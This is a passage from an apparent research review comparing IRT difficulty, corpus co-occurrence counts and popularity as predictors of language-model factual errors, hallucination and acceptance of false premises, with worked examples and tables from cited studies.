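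A prior gives a finite estimate by making extreme values implausible, but the estimate then depends on which prior is chosen. Take the three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 again, and suppose they all fail an item. With a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most likely difficulty is about 0.9. With a standard deviation of 10, it is about 4.5. The Rasch model also gives the same difficulty to every item that no model solved, so the scale doesn't distinguish a fact that the best model came close to answering correctly from one that appears in no training data.

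Even items that a few models solve can get difficulty estimates far above the ability of every model tested. In the MMLU audit, the most able model had an ability of 3.14, while item difficulties went up to 7.12. Easy questions cause the opposite problem. Zhou and colleagues found few items with a difficulty above 1, while their best models had abilities above 3. Strong models pass nearly all the easy items, so their answers provide little information about how those items differ in difficulty.

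### Guesses, refusals and wrong answer keys

Lucky guesses make items look easier than they are. The three-parameter model deals with this by adding a guessing rate *c*:

P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

With four answer options, *c* is about 0.25. In the earlier example, a model with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance on an item with a difficulty of 2. Guessing raises this to 45%. An evaluator who fitted the Rasch model to that 45% without allowing for guessing would estimate the item's difficulty as 1.2 instead of 2. When Paquin and Jain allowed for guessing on the science and maths items, the new difficulties correlated at 0.892 with the old ones. Models can also guess on open questions, for example by inferring a person's nationality from the name Giovanni.

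Refusals have the opposite effect. A matrix of 1s and 0s records a refusal as a failure, so a cautious model's ability is underestimated and the questions it declines look harder. Models can differ greatly in caution. On one set of obscure questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Treating refusals as missing answers doesn't work well either, because models presumably refuse more often on questions they would have failed. It seems better to record correct answers, false answers and refusals separately, and to fit one scale for failing and another for giving a false answer.

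Wrong answer keys can produce some of the highest difficulties in a test. Other researchers had rechecked 5,984 MMLU items and marked 374 as faulty. In the audit, the faulty items had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. An evaluator who picked the hardest items to study rare facts would therefore also collect many faulty items.

Discrimination can help find wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, strong models fail about as often as weak ones, which makes the item's curve flat. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong labels. Discrimination is much less useful for obscure facts, because when nearly every model fails an item, the results vary too little to show whether the key is wrong or the question is very hard.

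The wrong answers may be a better clue to errors in the answer key. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models from different companies rarely gave the same wrong answer to a rare question. If several of them agree on an answer that the key rejects, the key is worth checking. The models could still be wrong, though, if they learned the same error from a shared source or from each other's output.

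### Changes over time and between languages

Difficulty estimates go out of date as models improve. Part of the change comes from how the scale is set. If the average ability is always set to 0, the same item gets a lower difficulty when the pool contains stronger models, even if its rank among the items stays the same. Evaluators can correct for this by giving old and new models a shared set of items. But the order of the items can also change, as the comparison of early and later models suggests. A published question may also appear with its answer in the next generation's training data, which would make it easy even though the fact is as obscure as before.

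Translating the questions causes similar changes. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 smaller open models the same school maths questions in 11 languages and the same MMLU questions in 7, then fitted IRT separately for each language. The average rank correlation between the difficulties in two languages was about 0.5 on both sets. For the maths questions, the correlation ranged from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. The average correlation for discrimination was only about 0.1.

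Particular items became much easier or harder in translation, so these shifts weren't only due to some languages being harder overall. Science and medical questions kept their order of difficulty better than questions from other subjects. Poor translations could explain part of the disagreement, but they would also affect anyone using the translated test.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026), which studies cultural knowledge in different languages, instead assumes that each question is equally difficult in every language and lets a model's ability vary by language. This makes languages easy to compare, but the assumption looks doubtful given how much the difficulty of individual items shifted in Dhar and colleagues' study. It seems especially risky for local facts, which may be easy only in the local language.

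### Predicting difficulty for new questions

Adding a column for a new question to the response matrix requires running the question on many models. Truong and colleagues instead train a program to predict difficulty from the question's text. The program converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and learns how embeddings relate to difficulty. They report that the predicted difficulties work about as well for measuring models as difficulties estimated from answers to each question.

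In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 35 models on 2,000 difficult maths questions. They then trained a small network on pairs of questions from the same topic to predict which is harder. They predicted only the harder question in each pair because they expected predictions of exact difficulty to be unreliable.

The text of a question seems to be much less useful for predicting difficulty when the question tests knowledge. Paquin and Jain measured how well different predictors worked using R², the share of the variation in difficulty that a prediction explains. An embedding of each MMLU question and its answer options reached 0.127, while the question's subject alone, one of 57, reached 0.135. The rarity of the words in a question had practically no relationship with difficulty outside science and maths.

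Paquin and Jain go too far when they conclude that no method could recover most of the difficulty from a question's text. They used a small embedding model that probably knows few facts, and a larger model might recognise that a name is obscure. Their low figures also don't necessarily contradict Truong and colleagues, whose predictor covered 22 different question sets. That predictor could do well partly by recognising which set a question came from, and errors on single questions tend to cancel out when Truong and colleagues estimate a model's ability from many.

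### Looking for reasons

A fitted difficulty doesn't explain why a question is hard. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations. They fitted the Rasch model to answers from thousands of models on three sets of reasoning questions. Then they repeatedly showed Gemini 3.1 Pro a mix of easy and hard questions and asked it to explain the difference. A second model checked which questions each explanation applied to, and they kept the explanations that best predicted difficulty.

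On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, questions that required several linked calculations were 1.5 units harder than the others, and those that required working out a rate or percentage were 2.0 units harder. The largest effect, 3.7 units, came from the 1% of questions with a faulty reference answer, which the method identified without any instruction to look for such errors.

The explanations predicted the difficulty of new questions moderately well in maths (R² of 0.37) and better in logic puzzles (0.58). They did badly (0.09) on Winogrande, where the task is to work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. The other methods the researchers tried on it did no better, and most had an R² of about zero or below.

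Cui and colleagues also edited questions to test whether the explanations described real causes. Making maths questions harder in the way an explanation suggested lowered average accuracy from 45% to 30%, and making them easier raised it from 26% to 58%. Edits to logic puzzles had similar effects. They tested the edited questions on only 16 or 17 models, all fairly small, but accuracy moved in the same direction for most of them.

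None of the three sets tests recall of obscure facts, and the method would be hard to transfer to questions that do. A writer can make a maths problem easier by removing a step and still have much the same problem, but replacing Dante with a forgotten poet to make a question harder also changes the fact being tested.

### A ladder of six models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses a much simpler method than IRT. It sorts 1,400 questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing strength. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest reference model that answers it correctly.

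| Tier | Weakest reference model that answers correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | The research field of a well-cited computer scientist |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | The founding year of Eliot, Maine |
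| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | The research field of a little-known computer scientist |
| 7 | None | The country where Tadekho Hill is located |

Placing a new question on the ladder takes only six answers, and the tiers are easier to interpret than a Rasch difficulty of 1.7. But a single unexpected failure can put a question in the wrong tier. The date of the Battle of Hastings is one of the best known in English history, and it is in tier 3 only because the 7.6-billion-parameter model got it wrong. At the hard end, tier 7 includes nine questions that were each answered correctly by more than a quarter of 201 models.

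The method rejects any question that a weaker reference model answers correctly and a stronger one answers incorrectly. Six models can produce 64 patterns of right and wrong answers, only seven of which pass this filter. About 15% of the candidate questions were rejected for this reason.

The filter removes some bad questions, such as ambiguous ones where a small model's answer refers to one John Smith and a larger model's answer refers to another. It can also catch questions that a small model got right by luck, or whose answer key is outdated and matches only the weaker models' answers.

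The ladder also removes good questions. Suppose the six models' chances of passing a certain kind of question are 5%, 10%, 30%, 60%, 90% and 95%, rising steadily with strength as IRT would predict. If the models succeed or fail independently, the ladder would drop about 32% of these questions for breaking the required order. This in effect assumes infinite discrimination, meaning that the chance of passing jumps from 0% to 100% at some level of strength.

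The lost questions are unlikely to be a random sample. Four of the six reference models belong to the Qwen family, so a fact that Qwen's training data covers well but Gemini's doesn't will often fail the test. A question will also often fail if a small model answers it and a larger, more cautious one declines. Both cases reflect real differences between models, and removing them makes knowledge look more like a single quantity that grows with model size. Removing them also guarantees that the reference models do well on the tiers they define, which is why *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its main estimates.

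The sources of the questions also differ between tiers. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, but about 82% of its questions landed in the two easiest tiers whatever difficulty the prompt specified, presumably because it can only write questions about facts it has learned. The harder questions therefore come mainly from Wikidata (557 questions) and records of computer scientists (345). The remaining 97 are mostly handwritten. Questions about computer scientists make up half of tier 7 and none of tiers 1 and 2. They ask for a person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author, which is a different task from naming a capital. A fall in accuracy from tier 1 to tier 7 therefore partly reflects a change in the kind of question.

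Other filters remove questions that a model could work out by a rule, as well as researchers with very common names and researchers in machine learning, whose work may be unusually common in training data. A later check found 89 faulty questions among those that remained, nearly all because of shared names, and the main results exclude them.

An audit of the Wikidata questions shows that ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys can put a question in too high a tier. Some questions used names that fit several places, such as Putnam, so the revised versions add a country, year or region. This moved about 30% of the tier 7 candidates down to tier 5. Correcting a wrong answer key had the same effect on all five affected questions. The facts were as obscure as before, but the models could now identify the right subject or get credit for the right answer.

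## Which measure best predicts hallucination?

No published study appears to have compared human ratings, IRT difficulty and counts of training text on the same factual questions, so only partial comparisons are available. These favour the co-occurrence count as a predictor of whether a model will answer correctly. There is less evidence on hallucination, but it suggests that a model's confidence in its answer is a better warning of a false answer than anything an evaluator can count from the question alone.

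### What a fair test would need

IRT difficulty has an unfair advantage because evaluators calculate it from failures. Suppose four of nine models fail item A and four fail item B. A tenth model, the one under test, fails A and passes B. If the evaluator includes it in the pool, A's error rate becomes 50% and B's 40%, so the scale seems to predict the tenth model's failure, even though the two items are tied without that model.

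A fair test excludes the tested model and its whole family from the pool of models used to estimate difficulty. The pool must also be reasonably varied because, as Cui and colleagues point out, a single model's errors reflect both the difficulty of an item and that model's own weaknesses.

Evaluations have to count false answers and abstentions separately, because models with equal accuracy can hallucinate at very different rates. When Robertson and colleagues asked models to describe entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described the correct entity 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%.

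It helps to split hallucination into two steps:

share of items with a false answer = share attempted × share of attempts that are false

The invented figures below show what can happen when a model notices that it doesn't know something.

| Group of items | Attempted | False when attempted | Correct | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 95% | 10% | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Obscure | 40% | 70% | 12% | 28% |
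| Extremely obscure | 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 4.75% |

Accuracy falls steadily down the table, but the rate of false answers rises and then falls. A scale could therefore rank all three groups correctly by accuracy and still be nearly useless for predicting hallucination.

Grading can also affect which measure appears to predict hallucination best. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a correct answer can fail an exact match because the answer key lacks a valid alternative name. Lists of alternative names are probably less complete for obscure entities. If so, a study that counts every mismatch as a hallucination will overstate how well obscurity predicts hallucination.

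The last requirement is to check what each measure adds to the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. Developers can usually get this probability without extra work. If page views only repeat the information it provides, they don't help catch false answers. Developers can test this by fitting one predictor with confidence alone and another with confidence plus the measure, then comparing their AUROCs on new items. This check matters less to an evaluator who only wants to label facts as common or rare, because confidence differs from model to model and can't serve as a shared scale.

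### Comparing two measures at a time

In *RIDE*, Li and colleagues compared two of the three measures, error rates and IRT difficulties, on the same maths questions. Both measures came from 35 models, and they had similar correlations with human difficulty ratings. This is expected, because a Rasch scale ranks items exactly as error rates do when no answers are missing. The comparison didn't include a measure of exposure, which would make little sense for a maths problem anyway.

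*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quiz questions, comes closer to comparing human difficulty with exposure. It reports that models did much worse on questions whose answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people did about as well on those as on the others. So even a crude measure of exposure, whether the answer has a Wikipedia entry, reflected a difference in model performance that human pass rates did not. However, people and models weren't doing quite the same task, because the human figures came from a buzzer contest, in which players can answer before the question is complete.

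There is no comparable evidence for IRT against corpus counts. I expect IRT difficulty to better predict whether a model fails to answer correctly, because it reflects every cause of difficulty, including ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys, while a count reflects only obscurity. That wouldn't make IRT a better measure of obscurity. Nor would it show whether IRT predicts hallucination, since the IRT studies described earlier fitted their scales to right and wrong answers, without a separate category for abstentions.

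### Five indicators on PopQA

The cleanest comparison of counts with page views comes from Gottesman and colleagues, whose models had read only English Wikipedia. They plotted the accuracy of their model with 1 billion parameters on PopQA against five indicators:

- the number of passages that mention the subject
- the number that mention the answer
- the number that mention both
- the subject's page views
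- the answer's page views

Accuracy most closely followed the number of passages that mention both. The same pattern held in other open models, whose training text went well beyond Wikipedia.

This is good but limited evidence about accuracy. The models answered only 7.4% of the PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Larger models did better than smaller ones on facts with at least 100 shared passages, but hardly any better on facts with fewer. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the difference between frequent facts and the rest, and it is little help in ranking the rare ones.

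The study also doesn't measure hallucination separately. The models weren't trained to decline, and they had to complete sentences such as "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network". Nearly all their failures were presumably false answers, so predicting failure is nearly the same as predicting hallucination for these models. The two differ for a chatbot that has learned to say it doesn't know, because it can fail to answer without hallucinating.

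### What popularity adds to confidence

The five measures overlap a lot, since a famous film tends to appear in many passages with its director. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Popular but Wrong* using partial rank correlation. They ranked the questions on each measure, removed the part that the other measures could predict, and correlated what remained with accuracy.

Their questions ask who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia pages that mention both entities. They tested GPT-3.5 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

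With the other two measures held constant, co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with accuracy in 11 of 15 combinations of model and question set. On songs, it had the strongest correlation for every model, ranging from 0.21 to 0.39. On films, the subject's popularity correlated almost as strongly, and slightly more strongly for two models. On birthplaces, the answer's popularity had the strongest correlation for two of the three models tested, probably because a model that doesn't know where a player was born can name a big city and sometimes be right.

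Among questions with similar co-occurrence counts, models did better when the count was high relative to the subject's popularity. For example, twenty pages that link a little-known film with its director may cover most of what anyone has written about the film, while twenty pages about one detail of a world-famous film are a small part of the training text about it.

#### Are wrong answers more popular than right ones?

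Ni and colleagues argue that models tend towards popular answers when they hallucinate. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, its answer was more popular than the right one about 40% to 70% of the time, depending on the question set. For the open models, the range was 44% to 79%.

These figures are less striking than they look, because wrong answers picked at random from the correct answers to other questions would be more popular than the truth about half the time. The share would probably be somewhat higher, since models tend to fail on questions with less popular answers. On films, GPT-3.5's wrong answers were typically obscure, with a median of 5 language editions compared with 21 for the correct directors. Only the birthplace questions show a clear bias towards popular answers. On those, the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the truth in 69% to 79% of cases, and GPT-3.5 kept naming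 the same few cities.

The link between popularity and confidence is more convincing. When they answered questions about films and songs wrongly, all six models were more confident if Wikipedia often mentioned the wrong answer together with the subject (partial correlations of 0.14 to 0.66). For birthplaces there was almost no such link, perhaps because few pages mention a player together with any particular city.

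#### How much of the improvement comes from popularity?

If a model is right half the time when it is 90% confident, its calibration is off by 40 percentage points. Expected calibration error averages these gaps over all confidence levels, giving more weight to levels with more answers. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and the three popularity measures. The calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

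Almost none of this improvement came from popularity. When the researchers gave the same network only the models' confidence, the error fell to 0.052. A standard method of correcting confidence, which also ignores popularity, lowered it to 0.038. The models had been overconfident in a fairly regular way, so correcting their confidence required no information about the facts.

Popularity helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the co-occurrence of the subject with the model's answer raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. The table shows the percentage of answers that each predictor correctly classified as right or wrong, averaged over the six models.

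| Information used | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 81.9 | 80.7 | 68.7 |
| Confidence and the subject's popularity | 83.2 | 81.8 | 68.7 |
| Confidence and the popularity of the model's answer | 82.7 | 81.9 | 71.6 |
| Confidence and co-occurrence of the subject with the model's answer | 89.5 | 88.4 | 69.9 |
| Confidence and all three | 91.4 | 88.0 | 71.8 |

The second row matters most for building a difficulty scale. It shows that the subject's popularity, which is close to what evaluators usually call obscurity, added little or nothing to a predictor that already used the model's confidence.

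Most of the gain came from a measure that depends on the model's answer. Two models that answer the same question differently get different values, so the measure can't place questions on a common scale. Using it is also close to looking the answer up, because a developer who can search Wikipedia for both names could check who directed the film. Correct directors typically shared 9 to 24 Wikipedia pages with the film, depending on the model, while the wrong directors that models named typically shared none to two.

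The rule for combining confidence and co-occurrence still helped on a model it hadn't been fitted to, raising the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.861, and on a new type of question, raising it from 0.828 to 0.845. Ni and colleagues left out cases in which the model gave no answer, so all these results concern false answers among attempted questions and don't show whether any of the measures predicts abstention.

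### Counting word sequences

Zhang and colleagues' word-sequence counts predicted errors less well than the probability of the answer did. The counts had an AUROC of about 0.6 on two sets of general-knowledge questions, and no measurable relationship with errors on a third set, where each question came with a passage containing the answer. The researchers tested two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

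Counting the sequences in the models' answers gave odd results. Very frequent sequences were often false, apparently because they were stock phrases and not names. Less frequent ones were more likely to be real entities, and among these, a higher count went with a higher chance of being right. A rule that treats familiar wording as a sign of accuracy would therefore fail for the most frequent sequences.

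To see what the counts add to probability, the researchers trained classifiers on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Adding the counts raised a small decision tree's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open, the other general-knowledge set. These results are accuracies, so they aren't directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.6.

The second result probably has little to do with knowledge. A single probability threshold reached 64.2% on NQ-Open, so the tree without counts was a weak baseline. The results also varied a lot between random splits of the data. In addition, the tree with counts isolated a group of 57 bad answers in a narrow range of scores. In the examples the researchers give, the model had printed "Q:", as if starting a new question. Catching these answers is useful, but it doesn't require searching 1.3 trillion tokens.

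The grading was also crude. Under the main criterion, any answer that didn't exactly match the key counted as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know" and a correct name missing from the key. The study is a fair test of whether familiar wording helps to detect errors, and the results show that it helps a little.

### When a wrong answer has more support

Counting how often a true fact appears in the training data doesn't account for how often competing answers appear. A fact might appear hundreds of times, and a model might still give a different answer that appears even more often. The Kalai–Vempala bound can't explain these errors because it concerns facts that appear only once.

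One way to include the competition is to compare the true pair's co-occurrence count with that of its strongest rival. Let *n*(*s*, *a*) be the number of passages that mention subject *s* and correct answer *a*, and let *b* be the wrong answer of the right type that appears most often with *s*. Then:

lead = log₁₀ (*n*(*s*, *a*) / *n*(*s*, *b*))

The lead is 0 when the two counts are equal, 1 when the truth is ten times as common, and −1 when the rival is. If either count can be zero, the evaluator can add 1 to both. Here are two invented examples:

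| Question | Passages with the right director | Passages with the strongest rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed film A? | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Who directed film B? | 2,000 | 20,000 | −1 |

If film B had a very famous producer, most of what a model has read about the film may link it to the producer. The lead then ranks B as the riskier question, even though B's plain count is a hundred times higher.

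The formula can overestimate how hard a question is. Passages that mention Australia and Sydney probably outnumber those that mention Australia and Canberra, yet current models correctly name Canberra as the capital. A better version would count only passages that state the relation in question. The evaluator also has to choose the rival before seeing the tested model's answers, because otherwise the measure would depend on the errors it is supposed to predict.

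#### Knowledge overshadowing

A competing answer can also come from a different subject. "Happy New Year" is far more common than "Happy Groundhog Day", so a model might learn that "Happy" leads to "Year" and give too little weight to the word in between. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, and found that it grows as the common statement becomes more frequent relative to the rare one.

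The follow-up by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, put numbers on it. They trained models from scratch on made-up statements, with between 2 and 100 common statements for each rare one. Their measure *R* is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gives that answer to the common prompt, where it is correct. If *P* is the ratio of common to rare statements, the results fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

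*R* = α log(*P* / *P*₀)

Here α and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore increases *R* by as much as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. *R* also rose with model size and with the length of the prompt relative to the part that distinguishes the rare statement.

The researchers then used these lines to predict errors in models with up to 13 billion parameters after further training on artificial facts. The predictions were off by 8% of the actual value on average, so if the actual value were 0.50, a typical prediction would be about 0.04 too high or too low. This is strong evidence that imbalance can cause hallucination even when the training text contains no errors. It also means a fact doesn't have to be rare to be overshadowed.

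This result isn't evidence that the ratio would rank real questions better than a plain count does. The researchers controlled both frequencies exactly, and they say that precisely measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge is still an open problem. They also studied OLMo, whose training text is public, and found that more frequent knowledge tended to displace less frequent knowledge there too. For commercial models they offer only examples, such as Qwen naming Yoshua Bengio when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning.

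#### Do rivals explain real errors?

Results from Ni and colleagues suggest that rivals of the first kind, which appear with the same subject, explain only some errors. For the open models, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the correct answer did in only 5% to 16% of errors about films and songs. The share was higher for birthplaces, at 33% to 47%, and for GPT-3.5, at roughly 20% to 40%. Rivals of the second kind could still explain some of the other errors, because a director can be a common answer to questions about films without ever appearing with the film being asked about.

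Training experiments show that likely wrong answers can keep a model from giving the correct one. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) looked at several of a model's most probable answers to each PopQA question instead of only the top one. Qwen3-8B's top answer was correct on 16% of the questions, but the correct answer was among its most probable answers on 37%. Further training on facts raised its accuracy to 39%. When the researchers also trained it to give less probability to the wrong answers it had favoured, accuracy reached 49%.

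When the model was trained only on the contrast between right and wrong answers, its accuracy fell to 13%. It evidently needed to learn the right answers better as well as to stop favouring the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the favoured wrong answers to imbalance in the training text. But they found those answers by prompting the model, not by counting how often they appear in the training text, so the experiment doesn't test how well frequency predicts them.

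A language model gives every possible next token a score and, in the simplest setting, picks the token with the highest. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, subtracted the score of the strongest rival from that of the correct answer. They split the difference into a general part, linked to how common the tokens are, and a part specific to the question. Suppose the correct token has a general score of 2 and a specific score of 6, and its rival has 5 and 4. The correct token is 2 points ahead on the specific part but 3 behind on the general part, so the model picks the rival by 1 point.

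If a preference for common tokens caused most errors, removing the effect of token frequency should fix them. In models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, it rarely did. Raising support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers worked much better. In most of the models, this put the correct token first in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Weak support for the correct token seems to matter more than a preference for common ones, though word frequency is a very rough proxy for how often a fact appears.

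Competition may also matter more for some facts than others. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports how highly small open models ranked the correct answer when they were wrong but at least 95% confident. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 6 among Mistral-7B's possible next tokens. On PopQA the median rank was 42, and about a third of the correct answers weren't in the top 100. The two datasets differ in more than popularity, but these results would fit a pattern in which competing answers determine whether a model gets moderately well-known facts right, while for very rare facts the correct answer is barely a candidate and the plain count gives an evaluator most of the useful information.

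#### A famous rival can help

The most direct test on recent commercial models suggests the opposite. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions. Each gave the models only the names of two similar scientists and a description that fit both except for one fact, which ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 37.2% (DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning).

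In all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, models failed less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply tended to pick famous names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low reasoning setting was wrong 17.4% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous, and 34.2% otherwise. For GPT-5.2 on its high setting, the figures were 8.2% and 13.5%. A simple explanation is that the deciding fact concerns the wrong scientist, and models have learned more about famous people, so they can rule out a famous scientist more easily.

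Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from strong associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field, rather than from fame itself. They also offer a proof that a sufficiently frequent association can outweigh the correct one. But the proof assumes that the rest of the question doesn't change the balance between the two candidates, which is a strong assumption for models that get most of these questions right. They had no access to the training text, so they couldn't check whether the associations behind the errors were more frequent. The format also matters, because a model that has to choose between two names can't abstain.

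### Obscurity and false claims in newer models

Most comparisons so far used small open models or GPT-3.5. There is some evidence about popularity and false claims in newer models, but none of it compares popularity with corpus counts or IRT.

When Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 for longer texts about rivers, natural disasters and cars, it still made more false claims about obscure entities than about popular ones. Its factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for the most popular entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 for the least popular. Smaller models' scores depended even more on popularity.

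In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) found a less regular pattern. They asked models to list everything they knew about an entity as simple facts, and compared the lists with Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support. Recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the model mentions. They grouped the entities by how many statements Wikidata has about each one.

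| Model | Measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

DeepSeek V3.2 covered more of what there was to know about popular entities than about obscure ones, and a larger share of its statements had support. GPT-5.4 also covered more about popular entities, but a smaller share of its statements had support. Popularity made hardly any difference to either measure for Llama 4 Scout. Taken at face value, popularity would predict a larger share of unsupported claims about obscure entities for DeepSeek V3.2, a smaller share for GPT-5.4, and almost no difference for Llama 4 Scout.

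I wouldn't take GPT-5.4's falling precision at face value, because an unsupported statement can still be true. In the researchers' main experiment, only 7% of statements contradicted the sources, while 44% were neither supported nor contradicted. Twenty documents probably cover a smaller share of what people have written about a celebrity than about a village, so a true statement about the celebrity is more likely to lack support. The gain in recall is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on treating unsupported statements as errors.

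*HalluHard* (2026) tests the far end of the obscurity scale in a small experiment with 50 questions in each of seven categories. In the arts and in research, models did badly on questions about real but little-known things, yet were more likely to abstain when the thing was made up. This resembles the invented table above, where false answers peak among obscure facts and then decline. A rank correlation or a single AUROC could easily hide such a peak, so plotting false answers and abstentions separately at each level of obscurity, for each model, would be more informative.

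## Which measure best predicts acceptance of falsehoods?

Of the three kinds of measure, researchers have directly tested only counts of training text as predictors of false acceptance, and only on small models. The results suggest that it is easier to talk a model out of a fact that its training text rarely mentioned. No published study appears to have tested IRT difficulty or expert ratings as predictors. Several studies also found that rewording the prompt changes acceptance a lot even when the fact stays the same, which no scale of item difficulty can capture.

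Obscurity may work differently depending on how the falsehood reaches the model, so it helps to separate three situations. The prompts below are invented.

| Situation | Prompt | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| A question assumes something false | How old was Dante when he left Siena, his birthplace? | Points out that he was born in Florence |
| The prompt states something that conflicts with training | Dante was born in Siena. In which city was Dante born? | Gives Florence, or notes the conflict |
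| A user asks about a false claim | Is it true that Dante was born in Siena? | No |

A model that has learned nothing about an obscure painter can't detect a wrong birthplace in any of these prompts, so obscurity should make false acceptance more likely. But an unfamiliar name could also lead the model to respond "I don't know", which would have the opposite effect.

### Questions about things that do not exist

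Invented things are the extreme case of obscurity, because no training text mentions them. Jung and Gonen invented 62,411 for PhantomBench: 36,901 terms, such as "pericline circuit", and 25,510 named events, works and places, such as "Octave of Florian". They searched 2.3 trillion tokens of text for each name in four styles of capitalization and discarded any that had a match. A few of the remaining names may still refer to real things that the search missed.

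Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. They treated the inventions as real in 16.2% of answers about whether the thing existed and in 33.4% of answers about what it meant. The results varied more between models than between these two types of question. Over all the questions, Llama 3.1 8B treated 7.3% of the inventions as real, while Gemma 3 12B treated 73.3% as real. Every name has a count of zero, so exposure can't explain any of this variation.

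The next table gives the percentage of invented events, works and places that four models treated as real, depending on the question.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4 | 58 | 38 | 68 |

GPT-OSS 20B did far worse when the question assumed that the thing existed, as it had on its lowest reasoning setting, but this made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on "when" and "where" questions than on the direct question. Some of Llama's good results probably come from general caution, because the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstentions and found that 11 included a false claim about something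 related.

They also tested whether invented names can stand in for rare real ones, counting names with at most 15 matches in the corpus as rare and those with at least 500 as common. They calculated how often the model abstained in each of 64 settings (eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of names). Abstention on invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare names, but only 0.322 with abstention on common ones.

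A correlation across settings doesn't show which individual items a model will accept. Suppose one model abstains on 20% of the invented names and 20% of the rare ones, another on 50% of both, and a third on 80% of both. The correlation across the three models is 1, yet each model could be abstaining at random, regardless of how rare the name is. The result helps identify which models and kinds of question are risky, but it doesn't rank individual names by risk.

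The correlation also doesn't mean that the two rates are equal. It would still be 1 if the three models abstained on 10%, 40% and 70% of the rare names instead. So the result is compatible with the small experiment in *HalluHard*, where models abstained less on little-known real things than on made-up ones.

The gap between the correlations of 0.755 and 0.322 is better evidence that rarity matters, since general caution would affect common names too. But if models seldom abstain on common names, their abstention rates there fall in a narrow range, which by itself lowers a correlation. Each model also appears in eight of the 64 settings, so they aren't independent.

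### Models that reject too much

A model could get a perfect score on false assumptions by challenging every question. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) therefore included ordinary questions when they tested methods for catching false assumptions. In almost all their comparisons, the methods that caught more false assumptions also rejected more true ones.

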